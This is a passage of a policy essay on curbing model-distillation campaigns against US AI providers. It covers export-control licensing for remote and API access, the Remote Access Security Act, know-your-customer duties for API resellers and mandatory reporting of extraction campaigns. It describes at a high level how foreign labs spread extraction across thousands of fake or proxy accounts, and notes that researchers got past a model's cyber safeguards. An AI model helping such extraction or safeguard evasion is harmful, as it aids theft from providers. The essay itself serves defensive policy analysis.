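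The operator cannot get round the limit by splitting the chips between two connected buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. But the lab might be able to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could not easily combine them for one big training run, which needs very fast connections, but it could use them for separate experiments or to run coding agents.

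Data centres that were already selling significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some will have to stop selling or apply for a licence before BIS has responded to comments on the rule. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier sales "significant but contestable", so operators may challenge them. The rule exempts computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what to show shoppers or social media users.

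Separately from the 12,000,000 TPP test, BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

### Are a model's answers computing power?

Generating an answer through an API uses chips, so a developer that sells answers to a Chinese company could be said to provide it with computing power. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention APIs or model outputs, and the wording elsewhere could support either reading.

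The broad reading has some support. Section 744.24 covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a company, and BIS says the rule is meant to prevent the use of large clusters for "training or running" advanced models. When a Chinese company sends prompts to Claude, a data centre runs an advanced model for that company.

But BIS repeatedly describes its target as remote access to chips. A company that rents chips chooses what to run on them and can train its own model, whereas an API customer can only query someone else's model. BIS has treated hosted software separately since 2014, and it would probably have announced a change that affected every AI company with foreign customers. The narrower reading seems more likely, though data centre operators who are unsure have until January to ask BIS to confirm it.

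The answer may make little difference to extraction campaigns, because even the largest one reported, the Alibaba campaign, may have fallen below the threshold. At its peak of about 2.2 million exchanges a day, Claude would have produced about 51,000 tokens a second if answers averaged 2,000 tokens. If one H100 produces 500 tokens a second while serving many customers, the campaign would have occupied about 100 chips. That rate is a rough assumption and leaves out the work of reading prompts. The campaign would have passed the threshold only if answers averaged at least about 15,000 tokens, which is within the range Lambert assumes.

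Two other features of the rule would make it a poor tool against distillers even on the broad reading. First, it requires knowledge that an operator lacks if it believes its customers are small firms in Singapore. Second, it takes effect when chips are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. Chips installed in Virginia never leave the country, so the rule does not seem to reach an API that runs on them.

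### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove the difficulty by giving BIS power over remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to do so in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would add remote access to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of the internet or another network to access an item under U.S. jurisdiction from a different location. The access would be covered only if the Secretary of Commerce also determines that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk"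 to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences and punish unlicensed access. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of the risk, the planned method and the likely economic effects, but would not need their approval.

A closed model on an American server seems to fit this definition. Its weights and software are items, and an engineer in Beijing accesses them over the internet from another location. Baker McKenzie read the bill as covering hosted software as well as rented computing power, though they think many services may be excluded because the bill requires a finding of serious risk. After the September advisory on distillation, the Secretary would have plenty of material to support that finding for frontier models.

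In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), members mostly had chips in mind. Representative Bill Huizenga stated the principle as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Representative Michael Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese firm that rents a cluster of advanced chips in a foreign data centre. He also said the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text applies to any "foreign person", so a future Secretary could require a licence for a start-up in Paris.

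Since November, BIS has been able to use controls on the chips to deal with much of what Huizenga and Baumgartner described. The bill would now make the most difference to services that run in the United States, including the main American models, which the House barely discussed.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it there. Baker McKenzie suggested in January that the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

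BIS could try to control model access without the bill. An advisory opinion is only the agency's reading of its own rules, so BIS could withdraw its 2009 and 2014 opinions and argue that giving a foreign user full use of a program amounts to exporting it. But a company that challenged this could cite Lawler, who told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, who said current law did not explicitly cover such access. Congress would also have had little reason to offer BIS a power it already had.

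### How a licence for model access could work

The bill would create a power and leave the design to BIS. BIS would first have to decide which models need a licence and for which customers. It could draw the line in several ways, and most of them have a precedent:

| Basis for the threshold | Precedent or example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 10²⁶ under 4E091 | Better methods produce strong models with fewer operations |
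| Measured ability | The NSA's "covered frontier models", chosen for cyber skills | Testing takes time, and other skills matter to a rival lab |
| Amount of use | 12,000,000 TPP for rented chips | Small collections of answers can be valuable |
| Customer's headquarters or owner | Section 744.24 and Anthropic's own policy | Customers can hide who they are |

A usage threshold low enough to stop the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers would also catch many ordinary developers. The researchers selected only about 5,000 answers from o1. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 10 million tokens, which would cost $150 at $15 per million. A programmer with several coding agents could use that many in a few days. A higher threshold would leave most customers alone, but it would mainly encourage labs to use more accounts.

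The most workable version would probably combine a short list of models with a test of the customer's headquarters and ownership. Providers would need a licence only to serve companies from Country Group D:5 or parties on the Entity List.

In the chip trade, the exporter applies for the licence. For a model, the applicant would be whichever provider deals with the customer, because the developer often doesn't know who is using its model through a cloud platform or reseller. The rival lab would be unlikely to apply, though under the bill BIS could penalise both the lab and the provider for unlicensed access. A licence rule would work only if each provider also identified its customers, which the rule alone would not ensure.

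BIS could attach conditions to a licence instead of refusing it. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) already requires the buyer to have rigorous checks that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A licence for a Chinese carmaker to use an American model in its customer service might similarly cap the number of tokens and require the provider to withhold reasoning summaries and keep logs.

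Such a licence rule would mostly put existing policy into law for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since none of them offers its API in mainland China. It would affect other providers more. Because it would bind every American provider, a cloud platform such as Azure could not keep selling Chinese customers access to a model when the developer's own API was closed to them, and no American provider could win business by being less strict than the others.

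### Objections

US export control law largely covers items, and API access is a service, so some lawyers would say it is the wrong body of law for restricting access to models. But Congress can change the law, and sanctions law already restricts services. The Photoshop example also shows that the difference between an item and a service can matter little to the user.

A licensing rule for remote access would not cover the purchase of transcripts of a model's answers, which Anthropic says SenseTime made, because the buyer does not need access to the model. BIS could try to control the transcripts themselves as technology, but it would then have to distinguish them from the vast amount of text that people write with Claude's help and send abroad every day.

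Thresholds based on training operations also go out of date quickly. If a frontier developer matched Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in training operations, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ and fall well below the threshold. Thresholds based on chip performance cover more clusters over time, because each new generation of chips reaches 12,000,000 TPP with a smaller cluster. BIS can revise either number, but the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS had abandoned it, so revisions may be slow. Naming particular models, or basing the rule on where the customer is headquartered, would avoid most of this problem.

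It is also unclear whether BIS could handle the licensing work. The AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries, from India to the Solomon Islands, the same chip allowance, and ArentFox Schiff expected this to be a "compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS". Licensing model access could be more work, because a leading AI provider has far more customers than a chipmaker. If a provider had 10 million accounts and one in a thousand needed a licence, BIS would receive 10,000 applications from that provider alone. A near-total ban on a defined group of companies would produce far fewer applications, because providers would rarely bother to apply.

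Enforcement would still take people and political will. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected the company's sites that June. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. More staff would not have solved that kind of reluctance. Proxy networks that sell access to models would also be harder to investigate than Megaspeed, which was a single known company with physical servers that agents could visit. One network selling access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

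A licence rule could also discourage developers from reporting the campaigns they find. When Anthropic announces today that Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with Claude, it presents itself as the victim. Under a licence rule, it would also be disclosing that it had given a Chinese company unlicensed access 151 million times. Civil penalties under export law generally don't require intent, so its lawyers might well advise it to say less. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring knowledge, as it did in section 744.24, and by protecting providers that make reasonable checks and report campaigns promptly.

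## Should providers be required to check who their customers are?

A ban on selling to particular customers works only if the seller knows who its customers are. Banks have long had to check this under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, but no US law puts a similar general duty on AI companies. The government came closest when it proposed such a duty for companies that rent out servers, but it seems never to have completed the proposal.

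### The proposal for rented servers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers and could abandon one for another before investigators caught up with them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who they were. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI extended the plan to foreign resellers and added reporting on the training of large models.

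The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) turned both orders into a proposed rule. Cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They could choose their own methods, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. The bureau decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

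If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its "beneficial owners", the individuals who own or control at least 25% of it or otherwise exercise substantial control. Each provider would have had to certify every year that its programme was up to date and tell Commerce how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties.

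A cloud company would also have had to tell Commerce when it knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have needed only the customer's details and the fact that the training run existed. Such reports might have revealed something about extraction campaigns, since a lab that collects a model's answers still has to train on them somewhere, but only if the lab rented its chips from an American company or one of its resellers.

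Many commenters on an earlier outline of the rule supported better record-keeping, but others thought that competent hackers would evade the checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and web-hosting companies, objected to almost everything in the full proposal. It thought the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover a blogging platform. It also pointed out that a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. It quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American servers.

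The coalition also doubted that the emergency-powers statute behind both orders lets Commerce regulate the transmission of information. This objection would be stronger against a rule on model APIs, because a model's answers are only information. Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring API providers to check who their customers are.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. His own 2021 order remains in force. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule appears to have followed.

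Identity checks are nevertheless returning for customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to reassess how they vet customers because of BIS's November rule on remote access to chips. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) describes a June bill that would help cloud platforms flag suspicious customers. Both measures concern chips, so they probably wouldn't cover a lab that only sends prompts to a model.

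### The ban on foreign users in June 2026

For eighteen days in June, the government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality, and the company had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards on their cyber capabilities. Distillation does not seem to have been the reason.

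Anthropic said it could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Two weeks later, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The shutdown shows that customers were using Fable before 12 June, so Moonshot may have had longer to collect Fable's answers than the fifteen days its employee Randy Xian claimed.

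Lutnick's letter treated API access as an export, contrary to the advisory opinions BIS had issued since 2009. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal leaves it unclear whether Commerce could do the same again. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

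If Anthropic had already verified its customers, it could have kept serving at least the individual customers who were American. Business accounts would have been harder, because Anthropic might know that a New York bank holds an account but not which of the bank's programmers are Canadian. Identity checks are much better suited to excluding companies from particular countries, which is what a rule against rival-state labs would need to do.

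### From servers to model APIs

The 2024 proposal would not have covered ordinary API access. It defined a cloud service as one on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", but API customers send prompts to a model the provider chose. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposed borrowing KYC from banking, was also about computing power. Renting thousands of chips is a large purchase that relatively few customers compete to make. API access can cost a few dollars, and a provider may have millions of customers.

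Most of the proposal's parts could still carry over with some changes. The right-hand column shows one way to do it.

| Part of the duty | 2024 proposal for servers | Possible version for model APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Data to collect | Name, address, payment source, email, telephone, internet addresses | The same, plus headquarters and ultimate parent |
| Customers to verify | Foreign customers and foreign owners | Everyone who uses the strongest models through an API |
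| Repeat checks | When an account gains a new owner | Also after a new payment method or a sudden rise in use |
| Records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | The same, held by whichever company opened the account |
| Careless foreign resellers | Cut off within 30 days | Suspend at once while investigating |

Verifying only foreign customers would not work, because operators of fake accounts lie about where they are. Under the 2024 proposal, a company registered in Delaware would have counted as American. A rival lab could set one up, name an American as its owner and avoid verification. An honest firm in Paris would still have to provide its documents.

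The 25% ownership test also fits poorly because it covers only individuals, and no individual owns a quarter of Alibaba. A check on Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary might produce little more than a local director's name. Asking where the ultimate parent is headquartered, as BIS now does for rented chips, would immediately identify the subsidiary as part of a Chinese company if it answered truthfully.

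Even when a firm has a large individual owner, whether the provider records that person can depend on how it measures ownership. Suppose a woman in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives her 24% of the firm, just under the limit. But she controls the whole 40% stake through the holding company, so a provider that counts control should record her. A rule for APIs would have to specify the method, or providers would treat the same firm differently.

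Extraction campaigns divide their work among many small accounts, so a spending threshold that spares small customers from checks could spare these accounts too. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged 667 exchanges. At $15 per million output tokens, that is $20 per account if answers averaged 2,000 tokens, and $250 if they averaged 25,000, the top of Lambert's range. The accounts in Alibaba's spring campaign averaged 1,152 exchanges, or $35 to $432 on the same assumptions. A $1,000 threshold would have missed the average account in both campaigns, while a $20 threshold would catch many hobbyists.

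A threshold based on the model's ability would be harder to avoid. A provider could let anyone use its cheaper models but verify every API customer of its strongest ones. Verification would have to cover more than the top tier, since most of the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted Opus, the tier below Fable. For the remaining models, a rule could count accounts as one when they share payment details or prompt templates, much as BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres.

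Checking a customer once is not enough either. Just Security notes that listed Chinese technology companies have created new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A provider that verified a firm in January may be serving a different owner by March. Annual checks would miss this, and monthly checks on every customer would be a nuisance, so it makes more sense to repeat the check when something about the account changes.

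### Cloud platforms, resellers and aggregators

A duty that applied to developers alone would leave out the many customers who reach a model through a cloud platform or an aggregator.

Under the 2024 proposal, American resellers would have had the same duties as the cloud companies, though they could have adopted a cloud company's identification programme instead of writing their own. Foreign resellers would have been harder to bind by law, so BIS planned to reach them through their contracts. An American provider could have done business only with foreign resellers that identified their customers, and would have had to give Commerce a reseller's written programme within ten days of a request.

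A provider that learned of a reseller's failures would have had up to 30 days to end the relationship. That is too slow for a model API, because a lab could collect more than 60 million exchanges in that time at the rate Alibaba's operators reached in the summer. The proposal also did not cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries, which would be a serious gap if a developer sold API access through an office in Singapore.

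Defining a reseller is also hard. A company that sells access to twenty models through one account clearly is one, while a travel agency that uses Claude to answer questions about hotels clearly isn't, although its customers are in a sense sending prompts to Claude. Coding tools fall in between, because users can ask for almost anything and often choose the model. A workable test might be whether customers can send their own prompts automatically. Bulk collection usually needs automation, and the test would spare most companies that build a chatbot into their website. It would miss campaigns that run automated software on consumer subscriptions, so model developers would have to find those by other means.

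Aggregators may not want to give their customers' names to developers, which could poach those customers. They could instead keep the names and attach a fixed code to each customer's requests. The developer would then see that 50,000 requests had come from one customer, without learning which, and could ask the aggregator to investigate. But two aggregators would give the same customer different codes, so a lab could still hide the volume of its requests by splitting them between aggregators.

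A duty on providers to check who their customers are could only make it harder for the proxy services that sell Claude in China to open the accounts they resell. It would not bind the proxy services themselves.

### How well do identity checks work?

Banking is the obvious source of evidence, but there are few public figures on how often false identities pass. Banks can count the false identities they detect, but a customer who gets through with one usually looks like any other.

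The best evidence comes from a related industry, firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify the people behind the companies they create. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

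If AI resellers were as lax, a lab that approached five of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that skipped the check. If only one in ten were lax, a lab that approached twenty would still have an 88% chance. These figures assume the resellers behave independently, and a lab that can find out which resellers are lax will do better. A duty on resellers to check their customers would therefore do little unless somebody tests whether they comply.

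A provider can also carry out a check and still be deceived. In 2024 a journalist at 404 Media passed the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, using an image of a fake document from a website that charged $15. One case doesn't show how often such checks fail, but it does show how cheap an attempt can be. Deception is even harder to detect when the documents are real. If a proxy operator pays someone in Manila to open an account and hand over the password, the name, photograph and address are all genuine.

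For these reasons, the advisory committee may well have been right about hackers. But checks may work better against extraction campaigns, which need thousands of accounts, whereas a hacker may need only one server for a few days. Suppose a check stops nine out of ten false applications. A hacker would then get a server after about ten attempts, but an operator who wants 24,000 accounts would need about 240,000. The 216,000 failed applications would give investigators plenty of photographs, addresses and devices to compare.

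The operator could manage with fewer accounts by running more exchanges through each. With 240 accounts, the February campaigns would have needed about 67,000 exchanges per account. Such accounts would be much easier to detect by volume, so identity checks and monitoring work better together than either alone.

Checks also make bans last longer. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. An operator can create new email addresses almost for free, but can't keep using the same person's passport once the provider has blocked it. If borrowing an identity costs $20, then 24,000 of them cost $480,000, about as much as the answers themselves at the prices assumed earlier. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training would readily pay that, but would find it harder to recruit another 24,000 willing people after every wave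 of bans.

Customer checks would not stop a small team like the one at Shanghai Jiao Tong, which could collect the few thousand answers it needs through one account with a borrowed identity. They also would not stop a lab from buying saved conversations, because the lab never becomes the provider's customer.

### The cost per customer

BIS estimated that a cloud company would spend 20 minutes and $39 on each new account. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of banks by the compliance software vendor Fenergo, which put the cost of a single review at $500 to $4,500 and the time at 31 to 210 days. The gap is so large partly because BIS was pricing a quick look at a customer's details, while the banks probably had in mind full reviews of corporate clients, including checks on where their money comes from.

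The figures still give a useful range. For a provider with 10 million accounts, the cost depends mostly on how many of them it has to check:

| Accounts checked | At $39 each | At $500 each | At $4,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $390 million | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 100,000 | $3.9 million | $50 million | $450 million |
| 10,000 | $390,000 | $5 million | $45 million |

Stripe, a payments company, has offered identity document scans for $1.50 each, so 10 million checks would cost $15 million. Tracing a company's owners through two or three countries costs more because it takes a person, even with software. A sensible duty would therefore require providers to scan documents widely and review ownership only for companies that want heavy use of the strongest models.

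BIS's rented-server proposal covered a business very different from AI. BIS assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, while a leading AI provider might open that many in a few minutes.

Besides costing money, customer checks would make AI products harder to access. Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against giving people easy access to their products. A developer who has to wait a week for approval may try a Chinese open-weight model in the meantime and stay with it. The checks would burden small and foreign firms most. Providers would also hold millions of identity documents, which would attract thieves.

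Opponents can fairly say that the checks would place a large and certain burden on honest customers for an uncertain effect on a few labs, which have money, patience and perhaps a government's help to get around them. Supporters can reply that the checks target fraud, which is the part of the labs' conduct that is hardest to defend. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the United States should punish industrial-scale fraud and leave the ordinary technique of distillation alone. That argument is about sanctions, but identity checks make the same distinction, because a company that distils a model with the owner's permission can give its real name.

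The case for requiring customer checks is stronger if the duty is narrow. The calculations above suggest that checking everyone who uses the strongest models through an API would make large campaigns considerably harder to run, at a cost a big provider could afford. Extending full ownership reviews to every hobbyist would cost billions and stop few additional campaigns.

### Standards instead of a mandate

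Congress could also leave identity checks voluntary and try to improve them. In its March memo, IAPS proposed that NIST, the government's standards institute, develop minimum defences against distillation, covering access controls, monitoring, prevention and response. It thought these would mainly help smaller model companies, cloud platforms and aggregators, which often lack the expertise to design their own. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) likewise called for standards on detecting extraction, limiting abusive API activity and tracing those responsible.

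In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, put forward a bill along these lines, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the bill would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such attacks and distinguish them from the normal exchange of ideas and data around open models.

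The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" includes any organisation with headquarters in one of the four countries, and any that operates under the direction of a company there. The direction test could cover a shell company in Singapore that no Chinese firm owns on paper, which an ownership test would miss. But a provider would rarely know who directs a customer. NIST's director could also designate particular people and organisations, and providers would find a list of names much easier to apply.

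Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. That claim goes beyond Epoch AI's evidence, since Epoch doubted that distillation could cut a lab's computing needs tenfold. But the case for common standards doesn't depend on his figure, because they take few resources to write and a small aggregator could adopt them without hiring its own specialists.

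Voluntary standards help companies that want to keep distillers out but don't know how. They have much less effect on companies that prefer not to know who their customers are. IAPS points out that proxy services earn more as volume grows, so distillers are among their best customers. A legitimate aggregator that takes a percentage of each sale has a milder version of the same incentive.

A law could make resellers liable by imposing a penalty for each account that they opened without a reasonable check and that later turned out to belong to a rival-state lab. Each reseller would weigh its commission against the possible penalty and decide for itself how thoroughly to check. Liability works best against established companies with assets in the United States. A proxy operator in Shenzhen would ignore it, and a tiny reseller could close down and reopen under another name. Developers could guard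 against that by requiring resellers to pay a deposit before they start selling.

Too much liability would also hurt honest customers. If providers faced a large fine for every lab they missed, they would turn away any customer with a Chinese-sounding name or an unusual address, because they lose little by refusing an honest customer. A safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it follows an agreed standard, reduces that pressure. Similarly, under the 2024 proposal, Commerce could exempt a cloud company from the identification rules if it ran a good programme to deter abuse. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted clearer protection, because companies could not tell in advance what would qualify.

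For model APIs, a provider might qualify for the safe harbour by meeting NIST's standard, verifying users of its strongest models and acting quickly when it finds a campaign. It could then disclose what it found without admitting to an offence. But companies might do only what the standard lists, and rival states' labs could read the standard and plan around it.

Regular tests would help with that. NIST could hire people to do what Findley, Nielson and Sharman did and try to open accounts with false or borrowed identities at each provider and reseller. A company would keep its protection only if it blocked a high enough share of these attempts. The tests would also show how often false identities get through, which Congress would want to know before making the checks compulsory.

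## Who should be told when a campaign is found?

A provider that finds an extraction campaign can ban the accounts, but others could also use what it found. The same operators may be buying from another developer or a cloud platform, and the government may want to penalise the lab behind them. No federal law specifically requires the provider to warn other developers, cloud platforms or the government, so companies have decided for themselves whom to tell. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China in February, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee in June, and both have published some of their findings.

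### Voluntary reports to the government

Under section 4(f) of H.R. 8283, the model-theft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would set up a channel for owners of closed models to report extraction attacks and proxy services "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially". Commerce could not publish an owner's confidential information in its list of attackers or its guidance to industry without the owner's express permission.

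Section 4(f), a single sentence, doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over what it reports. It covers information sent to Commerce but not information Commerce might send back, though Just Security presumes that Commerce would share some in practice. IAPS notes that the bill doesn't expressly let Commerce pass reports to other agencies, which would need them to decide on sanctions, and proposes adding that power.

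It is also unclear who could use the channel. The bill defines an owner as an American person or company with enough legal rights to authorise or restrict other people's access to a model. A cloud platform whose contract lets it cut off Claude customers might qualify as an owner, but a small aggregator might not, even though aggregators see traffic that developers can't.

Voluntary reporting imposes little burden and has already produced most of what the public knows about these campaigns. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which made the main disclosures, all gain when the US government takes distillation seriously, whereas an aggregator that finds a lab among its best customers gains nothing by reporting it. Companies also choose when to report. Anthropic's letter of 10 June came within five days of the last traffic it described, but the company did not publish its much larger total for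 Alibaba until September.

The reports also don't follow a common format. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI listed some models twice and others that didn't exist at the time. A form with fields for each model's exact identifier and dates of use would probably have prevented most of those errors, even if it were voluntary.

### What a legal duty could borrow

Two existing reporting duties could serve as templates. A 2022 law requires companies in critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. CISA published a draft of the detailed rules in 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing them, so there is little evidence yet of how useful the reports are. For decades, banks have filed suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

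The last column shows how a duty to report extraction campaigns might combine the two.

| | Cyber incidents | Suspicious bank activity | Extraction campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A substantial incident | Usually a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more | Linked accounts with 100,000 exchanges between them |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect | 72 hours for a first notice, 30 days for the rest |
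| Recipient | CISA | FinCEN | CISA, which would inform other agencies |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public records requests | The bank may not reveal that a report exists | Exempt from records requests, but the provider may warn others |
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue over the report itself | Immunity for reporting | Immunity for reports in good faith |
| Failure to report | A subpoena, then court | Fines, or prosecution if wilful | A subpoena, then fines for concealment |

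The banks' experience is mainly a warning about volume. American financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in a year and filed 640,000 reports. Among the institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 640,000, investigators followed up on about 25,600 reports, or one for every 625 alerts.

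Investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, so reports that drew no follow-up may still have been useful. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports, including routine ones on large cash transactions, in investigations over the previous few years. A database of extraction reports could help in the same way, for instance by showing that one payment card had been used to open accounts with three developers.

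Banks file so many reports partly because missing one is much riskier than filing one that wasn't needed. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures to monitor and report money laundering. If an AI provider faced fines on that scale, it would report customers just for heavy use.

The number of reports depends on whether providers must report each account or each campaign. OpenAI has sometimes banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation in a week. At 20,000 bans a week, reporting each account would produce more than a million reports a year from one company. Reporting by campaign might produce a few dozen, which an analyst could read in full.

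The threshold for a campaign should be fairly low. A threshold of one million exchanges would have missed both the February DeepSeek campaign, which had just over 150,000, and Xiaomi's, which had over 400,000. A threshold of 100,000 would have caught both.

A reporting duty by itself also gives providers a reason not to look for campaigns. A developer with good detection would file all the reports, while a lax aggregator would find nothing and so have nothing to report. Banks can't avoid their duty this way, because the law also requires them to monitor transactions. An AI rule would similarly need a minimum standard of monitoring, at least for providers that sell high-volume access to the strongest models.

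Attribution is slow, and deadlines have to allow for that. But in the summer Alibaba's operators reached a rate of about 6.5 million exchanges every 72 hours, or 65 million every 30 days. A first notice could therefore leave out who was responsible and give only what other providers need to search their own systems, such as network addresses, payment patterns, the resellers involved and the wording of repeated prompts. The later report would add the totals, the suspected lab and the reasons for suspecting it.

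CISA is probably a better recipient for the reports than Commerce, although Commerce is a reasonable choice because it keeps the Entity List and has support in the House bill. Commerce regulates the companies that would file the reports, and if Congress gave it power to license model access, a provider's report could be evidence of the provider's own offence. CISA has no such power over AI providers and already runs a system for confidential reports. The 2022 law also stops regulators from punishing a company based only on its incident report, and a distillation law could copy that protection.

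The secrecy rule for banks would fit AI providers less well. A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a report, and investigators sometimes ask it to keep a suspicious account open so that they can follow the money. An AI provider that keeps a distiller's account open continues to supply it with answers, so the law should let the provider ban the account at once, even though the distiller will notice.

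Nobody prominent in Washington seems to be pushing for mandatory reporting of extraction campaigns. H.R. 8283 relies on voluntary reporting, and so does the AI Cyber Defense Act, which according to Johnson would also bring companies together to work on cyber defence. The closest state law is California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which requires frontier developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. It covers theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury, so developers wouldn't have to report an ordinary extraction campaign.

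Industry groups are the likely opponents. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the reporting requirements in the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, and business groups told CISA that its draft incident rule covered too many companies and events. CISA expected that rule to cost industry and government $2.6 billion over eleven years and to produce about 210,000 reports, or roughly $12,000 per report. A duty to report only extraction campaigns, applied only to sellers of the strongest models, would cost far less in total, but companies that now describe campaigns frankly might hand the job to lawyers, who would report the minimum.

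### What the government tells companies

Agencies may learn things that no provider can see in its own logs, such as which reseller a lab plans to use next, or that accounts at three developers belong to one team. The September advisory, for example, named StepFun, which Anthropic had not mentioned in either of its disclosures.

The White House promised to share information about these campaigns in NSTM-4, its memorandum of 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments: to tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help the private sector coordinate against the campaigns, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo took effect immediately, but its promise to share information does not give companies a right to receive it. In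 *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren welcomed a little "governmental fist-shaking" but said it would not frighten Chinese labs.

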